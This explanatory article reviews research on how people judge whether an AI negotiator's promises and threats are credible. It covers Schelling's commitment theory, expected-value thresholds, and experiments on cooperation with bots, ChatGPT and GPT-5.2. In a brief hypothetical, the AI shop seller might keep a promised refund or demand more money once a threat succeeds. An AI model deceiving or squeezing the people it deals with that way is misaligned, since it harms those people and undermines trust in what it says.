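# How people judge whether an AI's promises and threats are credible, and how they respond

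## What makes a promise or threat credible

A promise or threat is a statement about what its maker will do later, and it influences other people only to the extent that they expect the maker to carry it out. Economists and political scientists have studied this expectation between people, firms and states since the 1950s. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) systems too, because some bargain with people on behalf of a business or another person.

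Suppose a shop uses an AI system to sell a used camera. A nearby shop sells the same model for $200. The AI asks $210 and says the shop will refund $15 after a month, bringing the price to $195. It also says that if the buyer asks for a lower price, it will end the negotiation and sell the camera to someone else. The refund is a promise and the walk-out is a threat. Both are commitments, meaning statements or arrangements by which a party limits what it will do later. The buyer has to judge how likely the counterpart (the party on the other side, here a machine) is to do what it said, and then decide how to respond. That judged likelihood is the commitment's credibility, or *p*. The commitment's effectiveness is whether it changes what the buyer does, which can differ from its credibility.

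In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) asks when people become convinced that an artificial agent's commitments are credible, and how they behave once they believe or disbelieve them. The agenda is mostly about conflict among very powerful AI systems, but it covers people because humans may stay involved in many such systems' decisions, and their reactions will then determine whether a bargain or a fight follows. Clifton also asks whether research on automation bias, the use of an automated system's output in place of one's own checking, could help answer these questions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), including Clifton, list commitment and trust as one of seven risk factors. They argue that people and AI systems who cannot make believable commitments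 to each other will miss deals that would have benefited both.

### Why words alone may not persuade

The AI's sentence about the refund is what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that takes no effort to send, binds nobody, and cannot be verified by the listener. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of two colleagues who want to eat together. Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is driving to, and he has every reason to believe her. If he does, he will go there, and she will then want to go there too. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing, because the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. It is also self-signalling, which means that Susan wants Roberto to believe it only if it is true.

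The refund promise fails both tests. The shop wants the buyer to believe the promise whether or not it intends to pay, and once it has the $210, paying the refund costs it $15 and gains it nothing. The same problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. In Farrell and Rabin's version, Susan and Roberto choose how hard to work on a joint project. Susan's payoff comes first in each cell.

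| | Roberto works hard | Roberto slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Susan works hard | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan slacks | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan gets one more point by slacking than by working hard, whatever Roberto does, and the same is true for him. So both slack and get 6 points each, when they could have had 7 each by both working hard. If Susan says "I will work hard", she wants Roberto to believe her whether or not she means it, and even if he does, each of them is still better off slacking.

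Farrell and Rabin concede that people lie less, and question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. They also cite experiments in which people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma for moderate stakes behave as if they want to cooperate as long as the other player does. But these findings are about people dealing with other people, and a camera buyer may not show a machine the same good faith.

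Some threats need no special explanation. A firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does may simply be describing what would then be in its interest. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, was more interested in threats to do something the threatener would not want to do, either before or after the event. The AI's threat to walk out is probably of this kind. Suppose the camera cost the shop $150. If the buyer ignores the warning and offers $190, the shop makes $40 by selling and, unless another customer is waiting, nothing by refusing. A buyer who reasons backward from that last step will ask for the discount.

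In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder threatens beforehand to refuse anything under $5, and the proposer offers her $1 anyway. Refusing would cost her $1 and gain her nothing, so if she cares only about money she will accept, and a proposer who knows this can ignore the threat. Game theorists call a set of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium if, at every stage of the game, no player could gain by changing strategy alone. This concept describes people's behavior poorly here, because they typically refuse unfair splits, and Clifton points out that such a refusal amounts to carrying out a costly threat.

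### Three grounds for belief

A listener may believe a promise or threat for any of three reasons. The maker may have an incentive to carry it out when the time comes. The maker may be known to follow through whatever its incentives. Or it may have used a commitment device, an arrangement that makes breaking the commitment impossible or leaves the maker worse off for breaking it.

The incentive to keep a promise or carry out a threat usually comes from future dealings. A shop that depends on repeat customers and online reviews can lose far more than $15 by withholding a $15 refund. Schelling gives the example of a union that bargains with many employers, which can stake its bargaining reputation on one wage claim, while an employer with a single plant and a single union cannot. This works only if outsiders can see both the original position and the final outcome, because otherwise there is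 no reputation to lose. Parties that don't trust each other much can also divide a bargain into small steps. Two donors who each agree to give a million dollars if the other does may both be tempted to cheat, but if they take turns giving small amounts, neither ever risks more than one instalment.

It is not obvious who stands to lose when an AI seller breaks a promise. The shop risks losing customers in a way the software does not, so a buyer who reasons about incentives is mostly reasoning about the business behind the AI. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011) similarly argue in *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust* that any account of trusting an artificial agent must include the people who design and deploy it.

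An ultimatum responder's threat is credible because people are disposed to turn down insulting offers. Proposers who know this have a reason not to make such offers. Schelling describes a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists appearing irrational as one of four ways to make a threat plausible, along with binding oneself, putting up forfeits and leaving the victim unsure what would be rational.

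How a machine would display a disposition is less clear. Clifton notes that AI systems lack the signals that evolution gave people, such as visible anger. A track record could replace those signals, but Grodzinsky and colleagues explain that it may be unreliable because software can change abruptly, through a developer's update or by modifying itself, and people who formed their opinion of the earlier version may not hear about the change. But a program's record could build up much faster than any salesperson's, because thousands of customers can deal with the same program.

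Commitment devices work even if the person using them lacks good character, and they can work when the two sides expect no future business. Schelling imagines a man for whom a house is worth $20,000 but who wants to pay $16,000. If he merely says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller need not believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained by giving up his freedom to pay more. The central paradox of Schelling's essay is that bargaining strength can come from "the power to bind oneself". *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009), a review of the book that reprinted the essay, notes that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten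 credited Schelling with being first to show how much the ability to make firm commitments matters.

Schelling acknowledges that such devices have weak points. The house seller might find the third party and pay for the buyer's release from the bet, and any loophole the other side can see lowers credibility. Two parties can also bind themselves to incompatible demands at the same moment, in which case there is no sale. Promises need a slightly different arrangement from threats, because the recipient must be able to hold the maker to them. Schelling observes that corporations count the "right" to be sued among their privileges, since nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. For the camera buyer, the equivalent would be a written refund clause, or $15 held by a payment company that releases it on the due date.

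### How credible is credible enough

Belief comes in degrees, so the buyer needs to know how much of it a decision requires. Let *G* be the gain from relying on a promise if the maker keeps it, and *L* the loss if the maker breaks it. Relying brings *G* with probability *p* and costs *L* with probability 1 − *p*. Not relying brings zero. Relying pays on average if

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, or in other words *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

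In the camera example, the buyer saves $5 compared with the other shop's price if the refund arrives and overpays by $10 if it does not. With *G* = 5 and *L* = 10, the threshold is 10/15, or two thirds. A buyer who puts the chance of a refund at 60% should therefore go to the other shop, even though they think this one will probably keep its word. A $25 refund would raise *G* to 15 and lower the threshold to 40%, but a more generous promise may also be harder to believe.

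Experimenters reproduce this gamble with the trust game, in which one player can hand over money that grows and the other decides how much to return. A player who sends $10, which triples to $30, in the hope of getting $15 back faces the same problem as the camera buyer. The reasoning is close to the sociologist James Coleman's model, in which the decision to trust depends on the expected gain and loss. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* adds a complication from network marketing, where recruiters tell stories that make the downside of signing up friends and family look like a benefit. The gain *G* and the loss *L* are estimates, as *p* is, and a persuasive counterpart can influence all three.

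For a threat, change the case so that no other shop has the camera and losing it would cost the buyer $100. The AI now demands a non-refundable $20 on top of the price and says it will otherwise sell to someone else. Call the harm *H*, the cost of complying *c*, and the chance that the harm comes even after the buyer complies *q*. Refusing costs *pH* on average. Giving way costs *c* + *qH*. Giving way therefore pays if

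(*p* − *q*)*H* > *c*.

With *H* = 100, *c* = 20 and *q* = 0, the buyer should pay once *p* exceeds 0.2, even though the threat may still be a bluff three times out of four. Clifton describes a threat game in which the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 if the threatener follows through, while the threatener loses 2 by following through. Because of that loss, reasoning backward from the threatener's last move puts *p* at zero. But a target who sees a better than even chance that the threatener is stubborn enough to follow through anyway should give in.

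So a severe threat can work even at low credibility. If the harm were $1,000 and the demand still $20, complying would be the better choice whenever the chance of the threat being carried out was above 2%. Schelling said a threat can be too large to deter only if its size makes it hard to believe, as with a long prison term for overtime parking. In the formula, a tenfold increase in *H* strengthens a threat only if *p* falls by less than a factor of ten.

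It is easier to overlook *q*, the buyer's estimate of the chance of losing the camera even after paying. If *q* is 0.5, *p* has to exceed 0.7 before payment makes sense. If *q* reaches 0.8, no threat is credible enough, because paying the $20 would not be worthwhile even if refusing made the loss certain. A threat therefore needs an implied promise to hold back if the other side obeys, and Schelling describes a game that one player can win only by committing to both the threat and the promise. Slantchev (2014), in lecture notes on credible commitments, observes that threats are costly to their maker when they fail and promises when they succeed. Once the buyer has paid the $20, the AI has an incentive to ask for another $20. If people fear an AI because it seems ruthless, they may for the same reason doubt that paying will help.

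Both formulas describe someone who considers only average money outcomes. People may refuse to give in to a threat they fully believe because they resent it, or because they expect that yielding will bring more threats. Sometimes a credible threat also has little effect because carrying it out would do little harm. In the original exchange, the buyer could be certain that the AI would walk away and still ask for a discount, since the camera is for sale down the road and the buyer could lose at most $5.

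### Belief, stated trust and behaviour

A study that finds people "trust" an AI may have measured belief, stated trust or behaviour. To measure belief, researchers ask participants how likely the counterpart is to do what it said, sometimes with a bonus for accurate answers. To measure stated trust, they use questionnaires in which participants rate how far they agree that a system is dependable or honest. To measure behaviour, they observe what participants do when something is at stake, such as how much they send in a trust game, whether they cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, or the lowest offer they accept in an ultimatum game.

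These measures can give different results even when no one is confused. The buyer who gives the refund a 60% chance but shops elsewhere believes the promise, on balance, without acting on it, while the buyer who pays $20 at *p* = 0.25 obeys a threat they mostly disbelieve. In a trust game, one player may send $5 expecting a return and another may send $5 because keeping everything would feel rude, so researchers can't tell from the amounts alone which player expected a return. They can't learn much about credibility from behaviour unless they also ask participants what they expected.

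Philosophers also disagree about whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it. Giubilini illustrates the difference with a climber, who would feel betrayed by a friend who held out a hand but made no effort to pull, but not by a rope that failed. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, holds that AI applications are not the kind of agent that can be trusted, so people can only rely on them. Grodzinsky and colleagues define trust more broadly, as deciding to delegate something to another party, human or artificial, at some risk and in the hope of gain. On another view, a robot that plays its part in social life well enough will draw something like trust from people, whatever is going on inside it. *Keep Trusting* seeks a middle ground, treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a common core.

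The thresholds apply whichever side is right, because *p* can stand for either the rope's chance of holding or the friend's chance of pulling. The disagreement matters more for how people estimate *p*. Someone who sees the AI seller as equipment will want to know how often it has paid refunds, and someone who sees it as a kind of agent may also ask what it intends. The disagreement probably also affects how people react if the $15 never comes, because it is harder to stay angry at a faulty vending machine than at a cheat.

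## What people expect from an AI before it commits to anything

Before a camera buyer reads the AI seller's refund promise, they have some idea of what such a program is like. They may think that it calculates well, that it wants nothing for itself, or that the shop uses it to get more money out of customers. These beliefs give the buyer a starting value for *p*. Researchers study them by asking people to predict what a machine will do, or by keeping a game the same and changing only what people know about the other player.

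### How well people expect it to reason

People's expectations about how an AI reasons matter a good deal when it makes a threat. If an AI selling for a shop threatens to walk out when asked for a discount, a buyer who expects it to see that this would lose the sale should ask anyway. A buyer who expects a crude program that follows its script has reason to be careful.

Economists use a number-guessing game called the *p*-beauty contest to find out how much reasoning people expect from each other. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to a fraction *p* of the average, here two thirds. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 67, and nobody has a reason to pick a higher number. If every player sees this, the average can't exceed 67, so the target can't exceed about 44. Further steps lower the limit to 30, then 20, and eventually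 zero, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own number.

Zero isn't always the best choice, though. If two players pick 20 and 60 and the third picks zero, the target is about 18 and the player who picked 20 wins. The best number depends on how far the others will take the reasoning, and most people pick numbers well above zero.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the three-player version for a £3 prize in April 2024. Each student played against two other students and later against two large language models (LLMs, AI systems that generate text), ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average choice was 29 against students and 23 against the models. Half the participants chose a lower number against the models, by 18 on average, while just over a third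 chose a higher one, by 7 on average. The share who chose zero was 4.2% against students and 15.3% against the models.

Eleven students chose zero against the models, and six of them explained that the models could reason their way to it. More surprisingly, four expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose the same number and share the prize. Cooperating could not increase the total winnings, since the prize was £3 however many people split it.

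The evidence for a general shift is weaker than it appears from the averages. Everyone played against people first, so some may have chosen lower numbers against the models because they had thought about the game for longer. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which this contest came first, the gap between the averages shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The rise in zeros was somewhat more robust. A minority of students probably did expect more from the models, and strong strategic reasoners were overrepresented among them.

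The students overestimated the models' foresight. Given the same instructions, both models picked 50. The mistake didn't hurt the students, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who pick 50, but it could be expensive in a negotiation. A buyer who overestimates an AI's foresight may dismiss its threat as a bluff, only for the AI to carry it out.

The two expectations also lead to different predictions about whether an AI will keep a promise. A seller that reasons well and cares only about the shop's money will withhold a promised refund if it can, while one inclined to cooperate might pay it. So knowing that people expect AI to be rational isn't enough to predict whether they will believe its promise.

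### What people think it wants

People can apparently reason about a machine's incentives without believing that it feels anything. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) asked 299 people whether the players in an economic game felt a need or desire for money. On a scale where 50 was neutral, the average answer was 83 for human players and 26 for bots. When the question was whether bots behaved *as if* they wanted money, because of their programming, the average rose to 65. Answers about bots that collect likes on Twitter or avoid bans on Wikipedia followed the same pattern. The camera buyer can therefore suspect that the machine will keep the $15 without believing that it feels a desire for money.

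*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared people's responses to artificial agents and to human partners who did equally well at the task. People attributed less agency, meaning less capacity to start something intentionally, to the artificial partners (by 0.71 standard deviations) and held them less responsible for outcomes (by 0.51). By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

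Both gaps depended on the setting. The gap in agency was 1.25 when people met the agent face to face, but 0.37 and not statistically significant when they dealt with it through a computer. The gap in responsibility was 0.63 in studies that asked people to imagine an encounter, but 0.19 and not significant in the only three studies where they had one. Someone bargaining in a chat window may therefore attribute more agency to the software than people attribute to hypothetical robots in a questionnaire.

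Whether people see feelings and intentions in an AI probably affects whether they think it means its promises and threats. A person's promise is convincing partly because most people feel bad about breaking their word, and a threat partly because anger can drive them to carry it out. A buyer who sees no feelings or intentions in a shop's program can't rely on guilt or anger, and has to consider the program's instructions and what the shop stands to gain. This is an inference from the results of Zhou and colleagues, who did not analyse promises or threats.

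A friendly manner may bring some of those feelings back. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 interactions and found that people said they trusted a model more when it seemed warm, competent and able to understand another person's point of view. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that calling a model a companion also changes which mental capacities people think it has. A shop could therefore make its AI more believable to customers by changing the AI's personality, without changing the refund terms.

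People also have views about how a machine ought to behave. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate eleven possible ways of dividing £10 between two people when the recipient has no say. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report the general standard and not only their own taste. Some read that a person had chosen the split, and others that the person had left the choice to an LLM. Both groups rated an equal split highest. But the LLM group rated eight of the splits, including the equal one, lower than the other group did, and the difference was greater for selfish splits than for generous ones.

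In a second experiment, Niszczota and Antoniou used the ultimatum game with 1,505 people in the United States. Participants found it more acceptable to reject an LLM's offer than a person's, mainly when the offer was generous. They judged an LLM's refusals no less acceptable than a person's. A buyer may therefore see the AI seller's threat to end the negotiation as legitimate, but be less receptive to its proposed price than to a person's. Even a buyer who thinks the AI is entitled to walk out may doubt that it will.

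### What changes when people know it is a machine

People often cooperate less with a machine than with a person in the same game. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls this a recurrent finding. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, call it the machine penalty, a term they take from Bonnefon and colleagues. To measure it, researchers have to separate the effect of how a machine plays from the effect of what people think of machines.

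In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some played with another person and others with a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished persistent defection. Within each group, the researchers correctly told about half the participants whether their partner was a person or an algorithm, and told the rest the opposite.

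People who played with the algorithm cooperated 46% of the time, compared with 41% for those who played with a person. But participants cooperated about ten percentage points less with any partner they believed to be a bot, so the algorithm lost its advantage once it disclosed what it was. Another 190 people read beforehand that they would probably do better if they treated the bot as a human, but this made no apparent difference to their behavior.

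Labeling the partner a machine made no clear difference in the first round. A gap appeared in rounds two and three, regardless of what the partner had done so far, and lasted for the rest of the game. People may have begun with similar hopes for both kinds of partner, then given the supposed machine less credit for cooperating and less leeway for defecting. If so, a test that measured only first impressions would miss much of the gap.

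In many real negotiations the machine acts for a person, as the AI seller acts for the shop. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play a series of games in which an early version of ChatGPT could decide for the other participant. That participant kept the winnings, so anyone who took advantage of the machine was taking money from a person. The games included a stag hunt, in which cooperating pays best if both players do it but is risky otherwise, and a coordination game in which both players try to name the same planet.

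| | When a person decides | When ChatGPT decides for them |
|---|---|---|
| Send money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Name the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Average ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

In the stag hunt, two players who cooperate get 8 each and two who defect get 4 each. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. Someone who puts the chance of the other player cooperating at *p* expects 8*p* + (1 − *p*) from cooperating and 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from defecting, so even a selfish player should cooperate when *p* is above one half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player defects whatever the value of *p*. The fall in cooperation with ChatGPT in the stag hunt therefore suggests that some people expected ChatGPT to cooperate less, and didn't merely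 care less about how the other side fared. Participants' questionnaire answers suggest both motives. They rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people, and said they were less concerned about equality when AI made the decision.

Participants' doubts were only partly justified, since ChatGPT cooperated every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt. In the trust game, it often sent money but returned little, so senders were right to be wary. Dvorak and colleagues also tried telling participants that the model was following the other person's stated preferences, but this did not change how they treated it.

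When participants could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT would decide, they behaved as they did towards people, even though they expected others to hand decisions to the model fairly often. This complicates disclosure rules such as those in the European Union's AI Act, which requires transparency about AI-generated content. Dvorak and colleagues argue that such rules need support from measures that raise public trust, such as independent testing.

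Sharing money can make people trust a bot more, though it raises their trust in a person further. Makovi and colleagues ran five studies with 7,917 participants in all. In the main experiment, a player called the Helper could share money with someone who had none, and a Punisher could pay to fine a Helper who kept it all. An investor then saw what one of them had done and decided how much money to entrust to that player. Investors entrusted 54 percentage points more of their money to human Helpers who shared with a person than to those who did not, compared with a difference of 45 points for bots. When explaining their decisions, investors were also more likely to treat sharing as a sign of character if the Helper was a person.

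These results suggest that an AI gets credit for a good track record, but less than a person would. However, bots that fined selfish Helpers gained about as much trust as people who did so (19 and 21 points). Together with the ratings that Niszczota and Antoniou collected, this hints that people are more ready to take a machine seriously as an enforcer than as a benefactor. If so, being labeled an AI might reduce the credibility of its threats less than that of its promises.

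Makovi and colleagues think part of the discount comes from uncertainty about which norms apply to machines. They told some returning participants that 93% of people in an earlier study said Helpers should share, and the trust that bots gained by sharing rose from 44 points to 55. A larger experiment with newly assigned groups and a vaguer message did not reproduce this effect, but the message did raise the trust given to people who shared *with* bots, from 37 points to 46. Both analyses left out participants who did not believe the message. Telling people about a norm may help, but it is hard to say how much it helps or who benefits.

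### When the penalty appears

Pooled results suggest that the penalty is largest when people are simply being generous. In the review by Zhou and colleagues, helpful behaviour such as sharing money was 0.65 standard deviations lower towards artificial partners than towards people. Behaviour in strategic games was only 0.09 lower, with a plausible range from 0.18 lower to 0.01 higher. Dvorak and colleagues found that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma dropped from 56% to 49%, or about 0.14 standard deviations, which is within that range. The average difference in trust measured by behaviour was very close to zero, although results varied a good deal between studies. So one large experiment that finds less trust in a machine doesn't show that people trust machines less in general.

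Conversation seems to reduce the penalty an AI faces when people cooperate less with it than with another person. Anwar and Georgalos say this penalty is clearest in one-off games without communication, where people may defect against an AI that they expect to cooperate. In their laboratory experiment with 234 people, participants played repeated games with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. When they could chat with their partner before every round, they cooperated at least as much with the model as others did with a person. The experiment didn't include games between two people without chat, so it can't show whether chat removed a penalty or there was none to begin with.

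Being in a group may also weaken the effect of labelling a partner as human or AI. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when people see only anonymous totals for their group, the group's behaviour, not the partner's label, predicts whether they cooperate. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* adds that rewards and punishments can reduce the bias against machine partners.

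*AI aversion or appreciation* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, gives the broadest account of when people turn away from AI. Qin and colleagues conclude that people prefer AI to a human only if they think it is more capable at the task and see no need for personal treatment, and that otherwise they prefer the human. MIT Sloan gives predicting future sales as an example where both conditions hold. Most of this research compares preferences, such as who should make a forecast, so it can't establish when people will cooperate in a game. It does suggest a plausible guess about the camera shop. A buyer may accept that software is better at setting prices but still want a seller who will listen to their particular case, and Qin and colleagues would then predict aversion.

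### How quickly these expectations change

Most of the direct evidence suggests that the penalty doesn't fade as people get used to AI. Nearly half of the participants in the ChatGPT experiment had used the system before, and their experience did not significantly reduce the losses. In the 2019 experiment, fifty rounds with a cooperative algorithm didn't remove the bias either. However, prior use could mean having tried ChatGPT only once, and neither experiment followed people who had worked or bargained with AI for years.

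Stated opinions may be changing faster. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. They describe this aversion as changing quickly, strongly dependent on context and often an artefact of how researchers study it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated LLM advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, while participants in the earlier ChatGPT experiment rated AI slightly below people. However, the two studies asked about different roles. Also, only 64% of participants with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, so some of the low ratings for human advisers may have come from people who suspected a machine.

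The better ratings did not change behaviour. Participants deciding how much to donate gave similar amounts whether they received advice from an LLM, advice from a person or no advice. This may be because human and LLM advisers recommended almost the same sums on average.

Some of these expectations probably go out of date faster than others. Beliefs about competence depend on the system people have in mind, and most of the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, published between 2003 and 2024, used agents much less capable than today's. Standards of fairness may change more slowly, since Niszczota and Antoniou still found that people marked down an LLM's equal split in September 2025. The number-guessing results are probably the most out of date. Students in April 2024 expected ChatGPT 3.5 to reason further than it could, but someone who assumes the same of a current model is much more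 likely to be right.

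## When people believe an AI's promises

Most of the machine partners described so far chose their moves without communicating. A machine that can talk can also promise to cooperate. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could break that promise without penalty, but people often act on such promises from each other anyway. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether people also act on promises from machines.

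In *A prisoner's dilemma experiment on cooperation with people and human-like computers*, Kiesler, Sproull and Waters (1996) let people talk with a computer before choosing whether to cooperate with it. Many promised the computer they would cooperate, and then did. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* describes a later six-round experiment with an AI or human partner. When the partner began by proposing cooperation, 80% to 90% of participants agreed, and more than 75% kept their promise to cooperate.

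These findings are mainly about people's own honesty. Someone may keep a promise to a computer because breaking it would feel wrong, not because they expect the computer to keep its side of the agreement. To learn whether people believe a machine's promises, researchers have to see what changes when the machine can make promises too.

### Scripted promises

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, began with the algorithm S++, which had done best of the 25 they compared in repeated games against other algorithms. It did less well with people, reaching mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, though pairs of people didn't cooperate reliably either. The researchers then let both players send messages at the start of each round, and called the version of S++ that could do this S#.

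S# picks its messages from a fixed list, based on how it is about to play. Before the game, it uses the payoffs to work out a set of strategies, which the researchers call experts. One expert might offer a fair division and punish any departure from it, while another learns the best reply to whatever the partner does. S# also keeps a target, based on the points it estimates it can earn per round, and rules out experts that could not reach it. It then chooses among the remaining experts whose plans fit the partner's last proposal, or among all the remaining experts if none fits. It follows the chosen expert for several rounds, moves the target towards what it earned, and then chooses again.

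Each expert has its own script. Events in the game change the script's state, and each change produces a message. Because the same expert chooses both the messages and the moves, S# typically carries out the plans it proposes, so a partner who believes its messages will usually be right.

In the last of their studies, 66 people played three games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each other and with S#. Being able to send messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot talk to them, although it does much better with machines like itself.

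People were less reliable partners than S#. Many broke some of their commitments, and many stopped cooperating after cooperation was under way, which nearly always left them with fewer points. Crandall and colleagues estimated that if the human players had been as honest and loyal as S#, pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S#.

However, the computer screen hid who the partner was, and many participants could not tell S# from a person. So the study shows that a machine's promises can work when people may think they come from a human. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, cooperation fell when people believed their partner was a bot, so the same promises might not work as well if people knew they came from a machine.

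### One conversation with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos removed the disguise. They told participants in their 2026 experiment that they were playing with an AI chatbot, and GPT-5.2 could write to them freely. Each participant played seven games. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. The players chose at the same time and earned these points, with the participant's first in each cell:

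| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| Participant defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

As in any Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more points in a single round, but cooperating can earn more when further rounds are likely. Suppose the AI cooperates until the participant defects, then defects for the rest of the game. A participant who always cooperates earns 30 points a round for an expected five rounds, or 150 in total. One who defects from the start earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later round, of which there are four on average, or 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 in total. Two players who care only about their own points can therefore keep cooperating, as long as each expects the other to respond to a defection.

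Mutual defection can sustain itself too, so the participant has to guess which kind of partner the AI will be. Let *p* be the chance that it plays as just described, and suppose that otherwise it defects in every round. A participant who opens with cooperation, and switches to defection if the AI defects, expects 150 points with the first kind of AI and 4 × 17 = 68 with the second. A participant who always defects expects 105 with the first and 85 with the second. In the formula for relying on a promise, the gain *G* is 45 and the loss *L* is 17, so the threshold for *p* is 17/62, or about 27%. A promise to cooperate can therefore change what a self-interested person does here even if they think it is probably false.

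The 234 participants fell into four groups. One played the AI without chat. Another could chat with it for three minutes before the first round of each game, and a third for two minutes before every round. The last group chatted before every round with another participant instead of the AI. Every game with the AI started with a new copy that had no record of earlier games.

| Partner and chat | Participants | How often participants cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
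|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| AI, one chat before play | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

A single conversation raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points. Talking before every round added less than one more.

The 35-point estimate has a weakness, because the two groups that chatted with the AI were at Lancaster University, while the group that played it without chat was in Birmingham because the Lancaster laboratory had run out of new volunteers. Both sites recruited undergraduates and used the same software and instructions, so differences between the two student bodies probably don't explain most of such a large gap, but they could explain some of it. The comparison between one chat and many doesn't have this problem, since both groups were at Lancaster.

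### Why one conversation was enough

People seem to benefit more from continuing to talk when their partner is human. Anwar and Georgalos took their design from Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), who found that pairs of people cooperated 79% of the time after one conversation and 90% when they could talk before every round. Later conversations gave them a chance to repair an agreement after someone had defected.

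Participants had less need to repair cooperation with GPT-5.2. It cooperated in the first round of at least about 90% of games, whether or not it could chat. Cooperation broke down in 27% of the games that began with a single conversation, and the participant defected first in more than four-fifths of those. Participants who had agreed on a plan with the AI at the start rarely needed to discuss it again.

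The AI's steadiness may be only part of the explanation, though. In Dvorak and Fehrler's game, the computer misreported each player's choice one time in ten, so partners had to work out whether a defection was real, whereas GPT-5.2's partners always saw its true choice. Anwar and Georgalos also didn't test pairs of people who talked only once. Perhaps one conversation would have been enough between people too, if the game had always reported their choices accurately.

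Anwar and Georgalos did not ask what participants expected the AI to do, so we can't be sure that participants cooperated because they believed its promise. The two sides may simply have agreed on a plan. In a game where either cooperation or defection can last, a suggestion that both choose A lets each player know which pattern to follow, much as Roberto knew where to drive from Susan's message about the restaurant. The AI also discussed the payoffs in 78% of the conversations before play. Some participants may have learned from this that lasting cooperation would pay them more, and might have cooperated just as readily after reading the same explanation in the instructions.

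The AI also rarely made a promise without a threat. It promised to cooperate in 97.5% of the conversations before play and threatened to punish defection in 95.5%. In about half, it described tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's previous move. In another 17%, it warned that it would punish a defection for the rest of the game. So the rise from 49% to 84% is the combined effect of a promise and a threat, and possibly of an economics lesson. The threat probably helped, because participants who believed the AI would cooperate whatever they did could have earned more by defecting every time.

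The AI's consistent conduct may explain why cooperation lasted, but it can't explain why it started so high. Without chat, between 50% and 65% of participants cooperated in the first round, depending on which of the seven games it was. With chat before every round, 85% to 93% did. The gap was therefore at least 20 points even in the first round of the first game, before participants had seen the AI make a move.

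Experience also raised cooperation, but more slowly than chat did. Among participants who could not chat, both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. These participants had to learn from the AI's moves what others could learn from a short conversation, and even by the end they had not reached the cooperation rate of those who could chat.

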